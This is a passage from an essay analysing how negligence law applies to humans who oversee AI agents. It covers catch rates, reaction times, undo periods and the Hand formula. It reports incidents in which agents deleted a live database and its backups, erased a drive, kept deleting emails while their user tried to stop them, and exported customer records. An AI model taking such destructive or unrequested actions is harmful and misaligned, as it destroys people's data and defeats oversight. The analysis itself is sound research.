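In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks, failed its tests in two and contained a silent defect in two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%.

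Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. These results fit the legal practice of taking a person's training into account, and they suggest that skill in the work itself matters more than familiarity with the agent. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so an overall average is a poor guide to whether someone should have found a particular fault.

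Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time probably includes fixing the code, so participants would not necessarily have caught the missed defects with another five minutes.

Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's sincere statement that everything looked fine is therefore weak evidence that they checked properly.

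Few of the participants had stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

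One of the programs was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but it ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Either test would satisfy a rule that tells overseers to "test the output", so an overseer could follow the rule and still miss the fault.

Feedback helped the participants. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice may explain part of the rise. An obvious failure by the agent also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though this comparison is based on six people.

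Reading the agent's own record of its steps is another way to find a hidden fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

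The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each format came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart showed that process clearly, but not whether the agent had carried out each step correctly.

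For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an improved checklist into the full record. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, but when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A deployer that judged the new design by overseers' reported confidence would have overestimated how much it helped.

The record also does not always contain enough to reveal a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by groups of agents, most of which were trying to answer research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. In the other 28%, even a patient reader would have needed knowledge from outside the record.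 The model could read everything and knew that each run had failed, advantages that an overseer at work does not have.

### Automation bias

People who trust an agent's answer because its process looks reasonable may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. Trained professionals show this bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

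A permission prompt carries a similar suggestion, since the agent proposes only actions that are part of its plan. To reject the action, the overseer has to disagree with a system that has usually been right.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a longer-term version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing, and so is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them. They recommend that deployers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills.

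Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, and the experiments on catch rates were too short to measure any loss of skill. If they are right, though, an engineer who could have recognised a dangerous command in January may be less able to do so by December because of the job itself. The deployer is better placed than the engineer to notice and correct this.

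### What people do and what they could do

The reasonable person is not the average person, so a plaintiff's lawyer could object that these figures describe only what people usually do.

The objection is a good one against the 13.6% figure, because the testers had little reason to treat the commands as dangerous and Anthropic did not report how long they looked at them. The approval rate in ordinary use is no better as a measure of ability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A deadline can explain why an engineer approved prompts without reading them, but it does not show that the engineer was careful. It may also be useful evidence against the manager who set it.

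The objection is much weaker where people were clearly trying. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge the agent's actions, and even with the best display they let through 24% of the forbidden ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' second round, participants had just seen the results of their first three solutions, but they still missed almost half of the silent defects. Advanced programmers missed 43% across both rounds. A reasonable person with the same training and screen would probably miss some of these problems too.

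The participants might have done better if they had tried harder. One of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. None of the experiments put experts in charge of their own live systems for weeks, with one danger among thousands of prompts. Higher stakes could raise the catch rate in that setting, but the rarity of the danger would lower it.

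### A range from typical to careful

For each kind of fault, the table gives a typical catch rate and the rate careful people have reached under good conditions. Good conditions mean that the overseer has the relevant skill, sees the evidence on screen, has time to read it and works in short sessions.

| What the overseer has to catch | Typical | Careful, under good conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous or forbidden action in a permission prompt | 5–17% | 64–83% |
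| A wrong answer in a finished task | 39% | 65% |
| A silent defect in finished code | 28% | 51–57% |

For permission prompts, the typical range comes from Anthropic's testers, and the careful range comes from the two fullest displays in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. With those displays, volunteers caught 75% to 83% of the violations visible in the action itself and 64% to 73% of those that depended on earlier steps. The figures for wrong answers come from the least and most effective summaries that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared. For silent defects, the typical figure is the first-round result, and the careful range covers the second round and the advanced programmers.

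The figures for careful checking are probably too high for ordinary work, because between half and two thirds of the material in those experiments was faulty. For the engineer's prompts, a reasonable working catch rate is 60% for a careful 60-second check and 15% for a glance. The 60% is a judgement, set below the rates that volunteers reached with full evidence and above the 49% that students in Epping and colleagues' study reached when one cell in ten was cancerous. It is meant for prompts that make clear what the command will do.

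A careful engineer who catches 60% of dangerous prompts still approves two in every five, so approving the 80th prompt doesn't by itself prove that the engineer checked it carelessly. The mistake would be harder to explain if the prompt had shown in plain words that the agent was about to delete a live customer database, since people catch most violations of that kind when the evidence is in front of them.

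The engineer's 30,000 prompts a year include 7.5 dangerous ones, and an automated check that blocked 89% of them would let through about 0.8 a year. An engineer who caught 60% of the remainder would reduce that to 0.3, while one who did no better than Anthropic's testers would leave it almost unchanged. Even a careful engineer might catch less than 60%, because the commands that get past the check are likely to be the hardest to recognise. They would also be much rarer, at about 1 in 36,000 prompts if the engineer still had to approve everything else. A deployer would get more from the engineer's attention by asking for it on a few high-stakes actions.

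## Working out whether there was time to act

The catch rates for permission prompts come from people who could keep looking until they were ready to answer. The second engineer, who watches a live log, has only 4 seconds and could not save the database if recognising the deletion took half a minute of reading.

### The time test

Time available is the interval between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment at which someone could still prevent or undo the harm. Time needed is how long a person takes to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. An overseer can stop the harm only if:

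time needed ≤ time available

Neither is a fixed number, because people differ and the same person is faster on some occasions than on others. The test therefore sets an upper limit on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ chance of noticing × chance that someone who notices is quick enough

Suppose an overseer would notice nine in ten dangerous log entries, but would have time to stop the action in only one in ten of those cases. The overseer would then catch at most 9% of dangerous actions, and noticing every entry would raise that limit only to 10%. The true rate may be lower, since an overseer who notices in time can still misjudge the action or find that the stop button doesn't work.

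The two sides in a lawsuit could still disagree about when the time to act began. It should be counted from the first sign that a careful person could have seen, even if this overseer saw it later or not at all. Otherwise, overseers who watched less closely would seem to have had less time. If the agent wrote in the log ten minutes before the deletion that it planned to rebuild the database from scratch, the engineer had ten minutes to act, not 4 seconds.

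### How quickly drivers take back control

Some of the most thorough measurements of how long people need to act come from cars that drive themselves part of the time. In a handover, the car returns control to the driver, usually with a warning, because it cannot manage a situation.

In one simulator experiment, 27 people let the car drive for ten minutes. Then, 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve with one lane closed for construction, a voice announced that the automation was off. All 18 people who had 5 or 8 seconds stayed in the open lane. Three of the nine who had 2 seconds did not: one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. A later experiment with 30 people who had been watching a video gave similar results. These groups are too small to show that 5 seconds is safe. If a quarter of all drivers would fail with 5 seconds' warning, a group of nine would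 still have no failures about 8% of the time (0.75^9).

Takeover times vary widely across the wider research. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, measuring takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. In another, covering 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when a collision is imminent and more slowly when they are absorbed in another task.

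A driver can respond quickly before fully returning to the task. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites road tests in which people responded faster than they do in simulators. But drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving.

Some warnings come too late for anyone to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that left their lane about half a second after prompting the driver to take over. A driver who relied on the warning would have had about a fifth of the time drivers take to react on average. A driver who was watching the road might have seen the car drifting sooner and so had more time to react.

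### Taking control and preventing the crash

*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) tested whether drivers who take over quickly are also better at avoiding a crash. While the simulated car drove itself, some of the 75 drivers could see the road clearly. Others saw it through a grey filter or not at all, and some had a task to do. The full view then returned with an alert, and three seconds later the car ahead braked hard. A driver who did nothing would hit it after another three seconds.

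Drivers with a clear view and no task switched off the automation after 3.7 seconds on average, while those who had seen only the filter took 4.5 seconds. Yet every group began to avoid the collision after about 5 seconds. Louw and colleagues found that a slow takeover did not predict a crash, but starting to avoid the collision late did when they measured lateness by how fast the gap was closing. All 16 drivers who crashed started about 3.3 seconds or less from impact at their current closing speed, and all braked without steering. Some drivers who started just as late avoided a crash by steering. Every crash happened in the first of two emergencies, which suggests that experiencing the first helped drivers in the second.

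*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes earlier work with a similar result, in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent the collision.

The same distinction affects how a court should read an overseer's records. A click on the log 3 seconds after the deletion appeared would show that the engineer was alert, but not that they could have saved the database. The overseer also has to choose a response that works. Halting the agent does not stop a delete command that the database provider has already received. The engineer might have to contact the provider, and nobody can work that out for the first time in 4 seconds.

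### Why the slowest responses matter more than the average

Most takeover times are fairly short, but a few are very long, and the average doesn't show them. Liang and colleagues warn that a system designed around the average leaves slower drivers without enough time to act safely. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, found that conditions such as the amount of warning did not affect fast and slow responses equally. A change that improves the average could therefore help the people most at risk much less.

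For the second engineer, suppose that stopping the agent takes a median of 10 seconds and that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, with a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times). The share of people who can stop the agent within t seconds is then:

Φ(ln(t/10) / 0.5)

| Time available | Share who stop the agent in time |
|---|---|
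| 4 seconds | 3% |
| 10 seconds (the median) | 50% |
| 11.3 seconds (the average) | 60% |
| 20 seconds | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 98.6% |
| 60 seconds | 99.98% |

A few slow responses pull the average response time above the median, but if a deployer allowed exactly the average time, 40% of people would still respond too late. Slow responses can also come from people who are usually fast, such as an engineer who typically takes 8 seconds but may take 25 after glancing at another screen.

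The 10-second median is an assumption, and it is short for this log because it leaves out the time needed to find the right entry and work out what it means. Even if the median were 5 seconds, about two in three people would fail to act within 4 seconds. The few who would succeed are exceptionally fast, so failing to stop the deletion once it appeared is not evidence of carelessness.

### More actions than anyone can read

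The engineer may not be looking at the right entry. If it takes 15 seconds to read an action properly, including any file or command it refers to, one person can read four a minute. The agent takes 20 actions a minute, so the engineer can read at most one in five. An engineer who tried to read them in order would be 48 minutes behind the agent after an hour.

If the deletion looks like any other entry, the engineer's chance of reading it is at most 20%. Multiplying that by the 3% who are fast enough gives a limit of about 0.7%, or roughly one deletion in 150. An engineer could do better by scanning for words such as "delete", but software can do that faster and without getting tired.

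Developers seem to have adapted to this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers rarely monitored their agents in real time. They glanced at the work occasionally or waited for the final output, and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. That sign would not help them catch a deletion that takes 4 seconds.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check on the agent, even though they could take control at any time. To catch errors as they happened, users had to watch constantly, which is exhausting. When something went wrong, they typically reread the agent's history from the beginning, so understanding a problem probably takes longer in longer sessions.

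### Harm that was complete before anyone could react

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was highly autonomous in 54 of those 60. These are counts of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

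The deletion at PocketOS is one of the 60. The agent took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups, and on the assumptions in the table above, about 42% of people could stop an agent in that time. The time available was probably shorter, because the company's cloud provider, Railway, carried out deletion commands as soon as it received them. By the time a command appeared on the screen, stopping the agent might have saved nothing.

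In another case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. The first visible sign was a log entry made after the data had left, so even an overseer who read every entry instantly would have been too late to prevent the harm.

Wang and colleagues put the deletion of Summer Yue's emails in a different category because her first attempts to stop the agent failed. By the time she shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Each email could be saved until the agent deleted it, so a faster way to stop the agent would have saved some of them. When harm builds up like this, an overseer who delays could be responsible for the later losses but not for the first ones.

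### Holds and undo periods

A deployer can give the overseer more time to act in two ways. It can impose a hold, which delays an action before it takes effect, or an undo period, during which it keeps whatever is needed to reverse an action that has already taken effect.

If the database held every deletion for 60 seconds, the share of people quick enough to stop one would rise from 3% to over 99%. Holding every action would be less useful. If the agent waited out each hold, it would slow from 20 actions a minute to about one. If it kept working during the holds, the engineer would still face 20 actions a minute and could read only one in five, so the catch rate could not exceed 20%.

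Holding only the one action in 20 that could do serious damage avoids both problems. The engineer then has about one action a minute to read, and enough time to do so. The catch rate then depends on how often a careful reader recognises the danger, and the working figure for clear permission prompts is about 60%.

The hold has to be longer than the reading time, because actions can arrive close together. Suppose held actions arrive at random, averaging three a minute, and each takes 15 seconds to read. The engineer is busy 75% of the time, but a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 22.5 seconds before the engineer starts reading an action. At an average of one action a minute, the wait falls to 2.5 seconds.

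An undo period can provide far more time than a hold. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A deletion through the API, the channel that software uses to send commands, was immediate and final. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

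This difference was public. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with data lost on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour period for reversing a deletion applied only to deletions made on the website. A deployer that read the documentation could have worked out in advance that nobody watching its agent would have time to reverse a deletion made through the API.

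With 48 hours to restore a deleted database, the overseer no longer has to react quickly but does have to find out about the deletion before the period ends. In another thread, *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked Railway to restore a client's live database after the period had ended, and the company no longer had a copy. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour period ends on Sunday evening, before most engineers are back at work.

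An undo period also doesn't make every consequence of an action reversible. A customer whose database is restored after two days has still gone two days without it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one's own computer does not withdraw a version already released to the public, and cancelling a command does not erase data that someone has copied. It recommends describing undo in terms of consequences, not only commands.

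*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, its software prompts the user before any action in the three least reversible classes. The paper does not treat reversibility as a replacement for judging severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Someone also has to build a way to undo the agent's actions before it takes them. In one of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's temporary files, and it erased an entire drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

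*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back what an agent had done. The rarest kind of rollback reversed effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments and deletions.

### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

A driver sees the car ahead grow larger as the gap closes, and Louw and colleagues found that drivers responded more sharply the more urgent the situation was. An overseer reading a log has no such cue, because the entry for a disastrous deletion is the same size as the entry for a harmless search.

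Understanding an agent's action can also take far longer than understanding a braking car. The volunteers who judged an agent's emails and purchases typically needed more than half a minute per action with the full evidence. Checking a finished task took minutes. In the last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants had a loose limit of five minutes per task and averaged 233 seconds with the ordinary record and 221 seconds with the improved checklist. In the earlier comparison of three summaries, averages ranged from 390 to 525 seconds, but those times included thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

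These participants were reviewing answers to research questions, so their times overestimate how long a person needs to review a single plain command. They are a better guide when an action looks harmless on its own and the danger lies in earlier steps. If understanding such an action takes a median of four minutes, with the same spread as before, a 60-second hold would give only about 0.3% of people enough time. To give 99% enough time, the hold would have to last almost 13 minutes. A 48-hour undo period would easily be long enough if somebody looked at the action during that time.

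If an overseer can pause the agent at the first doubt and read afterwards, only the pause has to happen within seconds, and the figures for drivers are more relevant to that step. But the pause has to stop the pending action as well as the agent, and it has to be safe, which it may not be if the agent is halfway through restructuring a database. Pausing can also spoil work that was going well. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that an agent did not get back on track after an attempt to redirect it. An overseer who paused at every doubt would run that risk many times for each real danger.

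## Weighing the cost of a check against the harm it prevents

An overseer who has time to check an action does not always have a duty to check it. The engineer would need two hours a day to check all 120 prompts carefully at a minute each, and nearly all of them are harmless. The Hand formula is the best-known way of deciding when the law should require that effort.

### The barge with nobody on board

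The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The Anna C, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug that had come to move a nearby barge readjusted the ropes holding the Anna C. The ropes failed, and wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

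Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Earlier decisions about absent bargees pointed both ways. The same court had found fault when a bargee went ashore for breakfast, but had excused one who was away from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on his own business. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

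B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He said that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Because barges kept moving in and out in the wartime traffic, he thought it fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

The court held the owner responsible only for harm that the bargee could have prevented. The tug's men would have ignored any protest about the ropes, so the owner recovered its collision damage in full. It bore a third of the loss from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have called for the pumps. A bargee's job is much like an overseer's, so an overseer who was away from the desk during an unstoppable deletion might likewise be responsible only for the data that a quick call to the database provider would have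 saved.

### Counting only the harm that a check prevents

Precautions rarely remove a danger altogether, so, as Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, P should be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, gives the example of a railway whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Spark arresters costing $35,000 a year would cut the chance to 30% and prevent $40,000 of expected loss, so a railway that goes without them is negligent. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire, but it would cost $200,000 a year to prevent $100,000 of expected loss.

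For an overseer's check, the test becomes:

cost of the check < probability of danger × share of dangers the check catches × loss

A check that rarely catches anything is worth little, even when the danger is serious.

The cost of a check includes more than the overseer's time. Pandya adds opportunity cost, the gain that someone gives up by taking the precaution. Perry (2024) argues that courts should also count the harm a precaution does to other people, which courts have mostly ignored. In Perry's example, a bus on its way to a hospital could drive more slowly to make pedestrians safer, but a passenger who needs treatment would arrive later. An overseer can do similar harm by needlessly refusing to let an agent make a repair that customers are waiting for.

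### The engineer's 120 prompts

One in 4,000 of the engineer's prompts is dangerous, and a dangerous action costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $12.50 per prompt. A careful check takes 60 seconds, which costs $1.50 at $90 an hour. If the check catches 60% of dangerous prompts, it prevents $7.50 of expected harm, five times its cost, so under the formula the engineer should make it.

A five-second glance prevents even more harm per dollar. It costs 12.5 cents and, if it catches 15% of errors, prevents about $1.88 of harm. But an engineer who only glances has not done enough, because spending another $1.375 on a careful check would prevent another $5.63 of harm.

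An automated check that stops 89% of dangerous commands, the share it blocked in Anthropic's experiment, reduces the expected harm to about $1.38 per prompt. A careful human check would then prevent about 83 cents of harm for $1.50, so the formula no longer requires it. The formula doesn't require a glance either, because a glance that catches 5.2% of the remaining dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, prevents about 7 cents of harm for 12.5 cents.

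| What the engineer adds | Cost per prompt | Harm prevented per prompt | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance, with no automated check | $0.125 | $1.88 | Yes |
| A careful check in place of the glance | $1.375 | $5.63 | Yes |
| A glance, after the automated check | $0.125 | $0.07 | No |
| A careful check, after the automated check | $1.50 | $0.83 | No |

The third row shows why the cost of a check should be compared with the harm it prevents, not with all the harm at stake. Comparing the 12.5 cents with the whole remaining $1.38 would wrongly suggest that the engineer had to glance at everything. In the fourth row, even a perfect check would cost more than the $1.38 of harm left to prevent.

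A plaintiff might reply that the two checks together prevent about $11.95 of harm and cost little more than $1.50. Pandya explains that lawyers can defend precautions as a bundle when they work better together than apart, but these two overlap, since the automated check catches most of what the engineer would catch. Nearly all the benefit comes from the automated check, and the engineer's check still costs more than the additional harm it prevents.

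Needless refusals make the engineer's check more expensive. If the engineer needlessly refuses about 6% of prompts, as the people in Yan's experiment did, and each refusal wastes ten minutes of work, or $15, the average cost of a careful check rises by 90 cents to $2.40. That is still far below the $7.50 the check saves when there is no automated check.

### When careful checking is worth it again

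If the possible loss is large enough, the overseer can again have a duty to check carefully. With the automated check in place, a careful check prevents harm in about 1 in 60,600 prompts (1/4,000 × 11% × 60%), so it is worth $1.50 once the loss is more than about $91,000. Including needless refusals raises that threshold to about $145,000.

Both thresholds are probably too low, because they are based on the engineer catching commands that the automated check misses as often as any others. Anthropic's testers caught those commands only about a third as often. If a careful engineer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 21%, the threshold would be roughly $260,000, even without counting needless refusals. The potential harm from an agent that can destroy a database worth millions is well above all of these thresholds.

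The calculation so far treats every prompt as equally risky, but an engineer would not. Suppose that 6 of the 120 daily prompts could change a live system and that only those six carry any danger. One in 200 such prompts is then dangerous. Each still carries $27.50 of expected harm after the automated check, and a careful check costs $1.50 and prevents $16.50 of that harm. Even if the engineer catches only 21% of the dangerous commands that the automated check misses, the careful check prevents nearly $6 of harm. The formula therefore requires six minutes of careful checking a day and none for the other 114 prompts.

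If the 80th prompt made clear that the agent was about to delete a customer database, it belonged among the six, and approving it after a glance was careless even with the automated check switched on. If it looked like a routine command, a glance was enough with the automated check on, but without one the engineer should have spent the minute checking it.

A precaution that makes the loss smaller can also end the duty to check. Without the automated check, a careful check of an ordinary prompt is worth its $1.50 cost only if the loss would be more than $10,000. If the deployer keeps backups that the agent cannot reach, and restoring one costs $2,000, the loss falls to that amount and the check prevents only 30 cents of harm on average.

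### Tired overseers

The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. If a careful engineer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60% to about 18%. With no automated check, a careful look costing $1.50 would then prevent about $2.20 of harm. The formula would still require it, but its net benefit would fall from $6.00 to about 70 cents. With the automated check, the minimum loss that justifies a careful look at an ordinary prompt would rise from $91,000 to about $310,000.

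The catch rate in the formula is that of a careful person in the same position, so an engineer who stopped reading after lunch cannot use their own low catch rate as a defence. This partly answers the objection that the formula seems to reward inattention by requiring less checking from people who are worse at it.

Tiredness makes other precautions more valuable. A ten-minute break costs $15. If it restored the engineer's catch rate from 18% to 60% for the next 50 prompts, it would prevent about $265 of expected harm when there is no automated check. Even a break that recovered a tenth of the lost performance would save about $26. So a deployer that makes an engineer answer 120 prompts without a pause may be careless even if the engineer is not. Anthropic reports that the automated check, by contrast, blocked the same share of commands however long the session had lasted.

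### Common practice and *The T.J. Hooper*

The engineer could point out that hardly anyone reads every prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed all permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all prompts bypassed.

The leading case on this defence is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale, and lost two barges off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their owner had not supplied radios and the crews' own sets did not work. Only one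 company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

Judge Hand still held the tugs liable, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what prudence requires.

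Common practice still counts as evidence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand thought that if bargees customarily went ashore at night, custom should perhaps decide the matter. A custom is more persuasive when it reflects experience of what works. The fact that users turn off prompts because they are annoying gives little evidence of whether the prompts prevent harm. The users' practice would be better evidence if they had switched to an automated check and recorded fewer losses.

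### When leaving out the automated check is a breach

Like the radio, the automated check is already used by some businesses, including Adobe and the health company Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic no longer charges individual and team customers for the extra computing the check uses. The main cost is needless blocks, which affected 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's test. At $15 each, these blocks cost about 6 cents per action, while the check prevents about $11.13 of expected harm.

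In English law, an AI tool's better average accuracy may not be enough to create a duty to use it. Amelie Sophie Berz argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* that users often cannot tell how reliable a tool would be in their own work, or whether it would outperform their own judgment. For example, a doctor's patients may differ from the people whose data trained and tested a diagnostic tool. Berz thinks a duty usually requires more information about how the tool works, or guidance from a body able to assess it.

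This is a reasonable worry about the 89% figure, which comes from planted commands. Anthropic also reports results from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and careful users may have preferred one over the other.

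The uncertainty matters less here than it does for Berz's doctor, who may have to choose between the tool's diagnosis and a different one. The deployer can add the automated check and keep human review for important actions, and a mistaken block usually causes only some delay. By the engineer's figures, the check would be worth using even if it stopped only 1 in 100 dangerous commands, because it would prevent 12.5 cents of harm for about 6 cents.

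The same uncertainty matters much more to a deployer that wants to stop human checks. A careful human check of ordinary prompts costs $1.50, and it prevents more harm than that when the automated check stops fewer than 80% of dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automated check stopped 83% of the real overreaching actions. At that rate, the human check would prevent $1.28 of harm, slightly less than it costs. But the test included 52 such actions, too few to rule out a true rate below 80%. A deployer therefore has good reason to switch the automated check on now, but should measure how well it works on its own systems before telling engineers to stop reading the prompts.

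The breach is clearest once the check is available for the agent in use and the deployer has had a fair chance to test it. Anthropic left the check optional for its largest business customers in August 2026 so that their administrators could review the change. A company that spent a month on that review would not be lagging in Hand's sense. A company that let its agent change live databases for a year with neither an automated check nor careful human review would have a weak defence, even if its competitors did the same.

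A deployer could instead use a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the agent away from anything it could damage. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. A company that already has a good sandbox may gain little from the automated check, in which case it could reasonably omit the check.

### Checking what only the machine can see

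Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula can fail when applied to human oversight. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool because it can detect tumours from patterns that no human eye can see. A doctor could not see those patterns to verify the result. Htin concludes that B, the burden of checking, "effectively approaches infinity", which makes the calculation void or excuses the doctor from liability.

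The doctor should not be liable for failing to see something invisible on the scan, because a second look would not catch it either. Looking again would take only a few minutes, but the share of dangers caught would be zero, so the test does not justify even that small burden.

This matters because an infinite burden would suggest that no precaution could be worthwhile. Even if a second look is worthless, other precautions may still be worthwhile. The hospital might order a biopsy or another kind of scan before operating, or compare the tool's past results with what later happened to the patients. Each has a finite burden and prevents some harm, so the formula still works. Htin also proposes duties for the firms that build and deploy such systems, and those duties make sense only if their burden is finite.

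Few permission prompts resemble the invisible tumour, since a trained engineer can recognise a deletion. Code that an agent has written is harder to check, because a reviewer may be able to understand every line but not have time to read them all. A proper review that took 25 hours would cost $2,250 at the engineer's rate, which would be absurdly expensive for a change to a company's lunch menu but cheap for a change to its payment system.

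Htin is more persuasive about hindsight. After an accident, people tend to assume that someone must have failed to take a precaution. A court that uses the formula has to consider the probability as it stood before the accident. For the 80th prompt, that was 1 in 4,000 unless something on the screen suggested a greater danger.

### Objections to the formula

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Pandya notes that Hand warned in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the factors are hard to estimate. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks AI makes them even harder to estimate because it is opaque and unpredictable. But Herbosch would still hold users accountable to the extent that they can understand the risk, for example when a doctor knows a tool's error rate.

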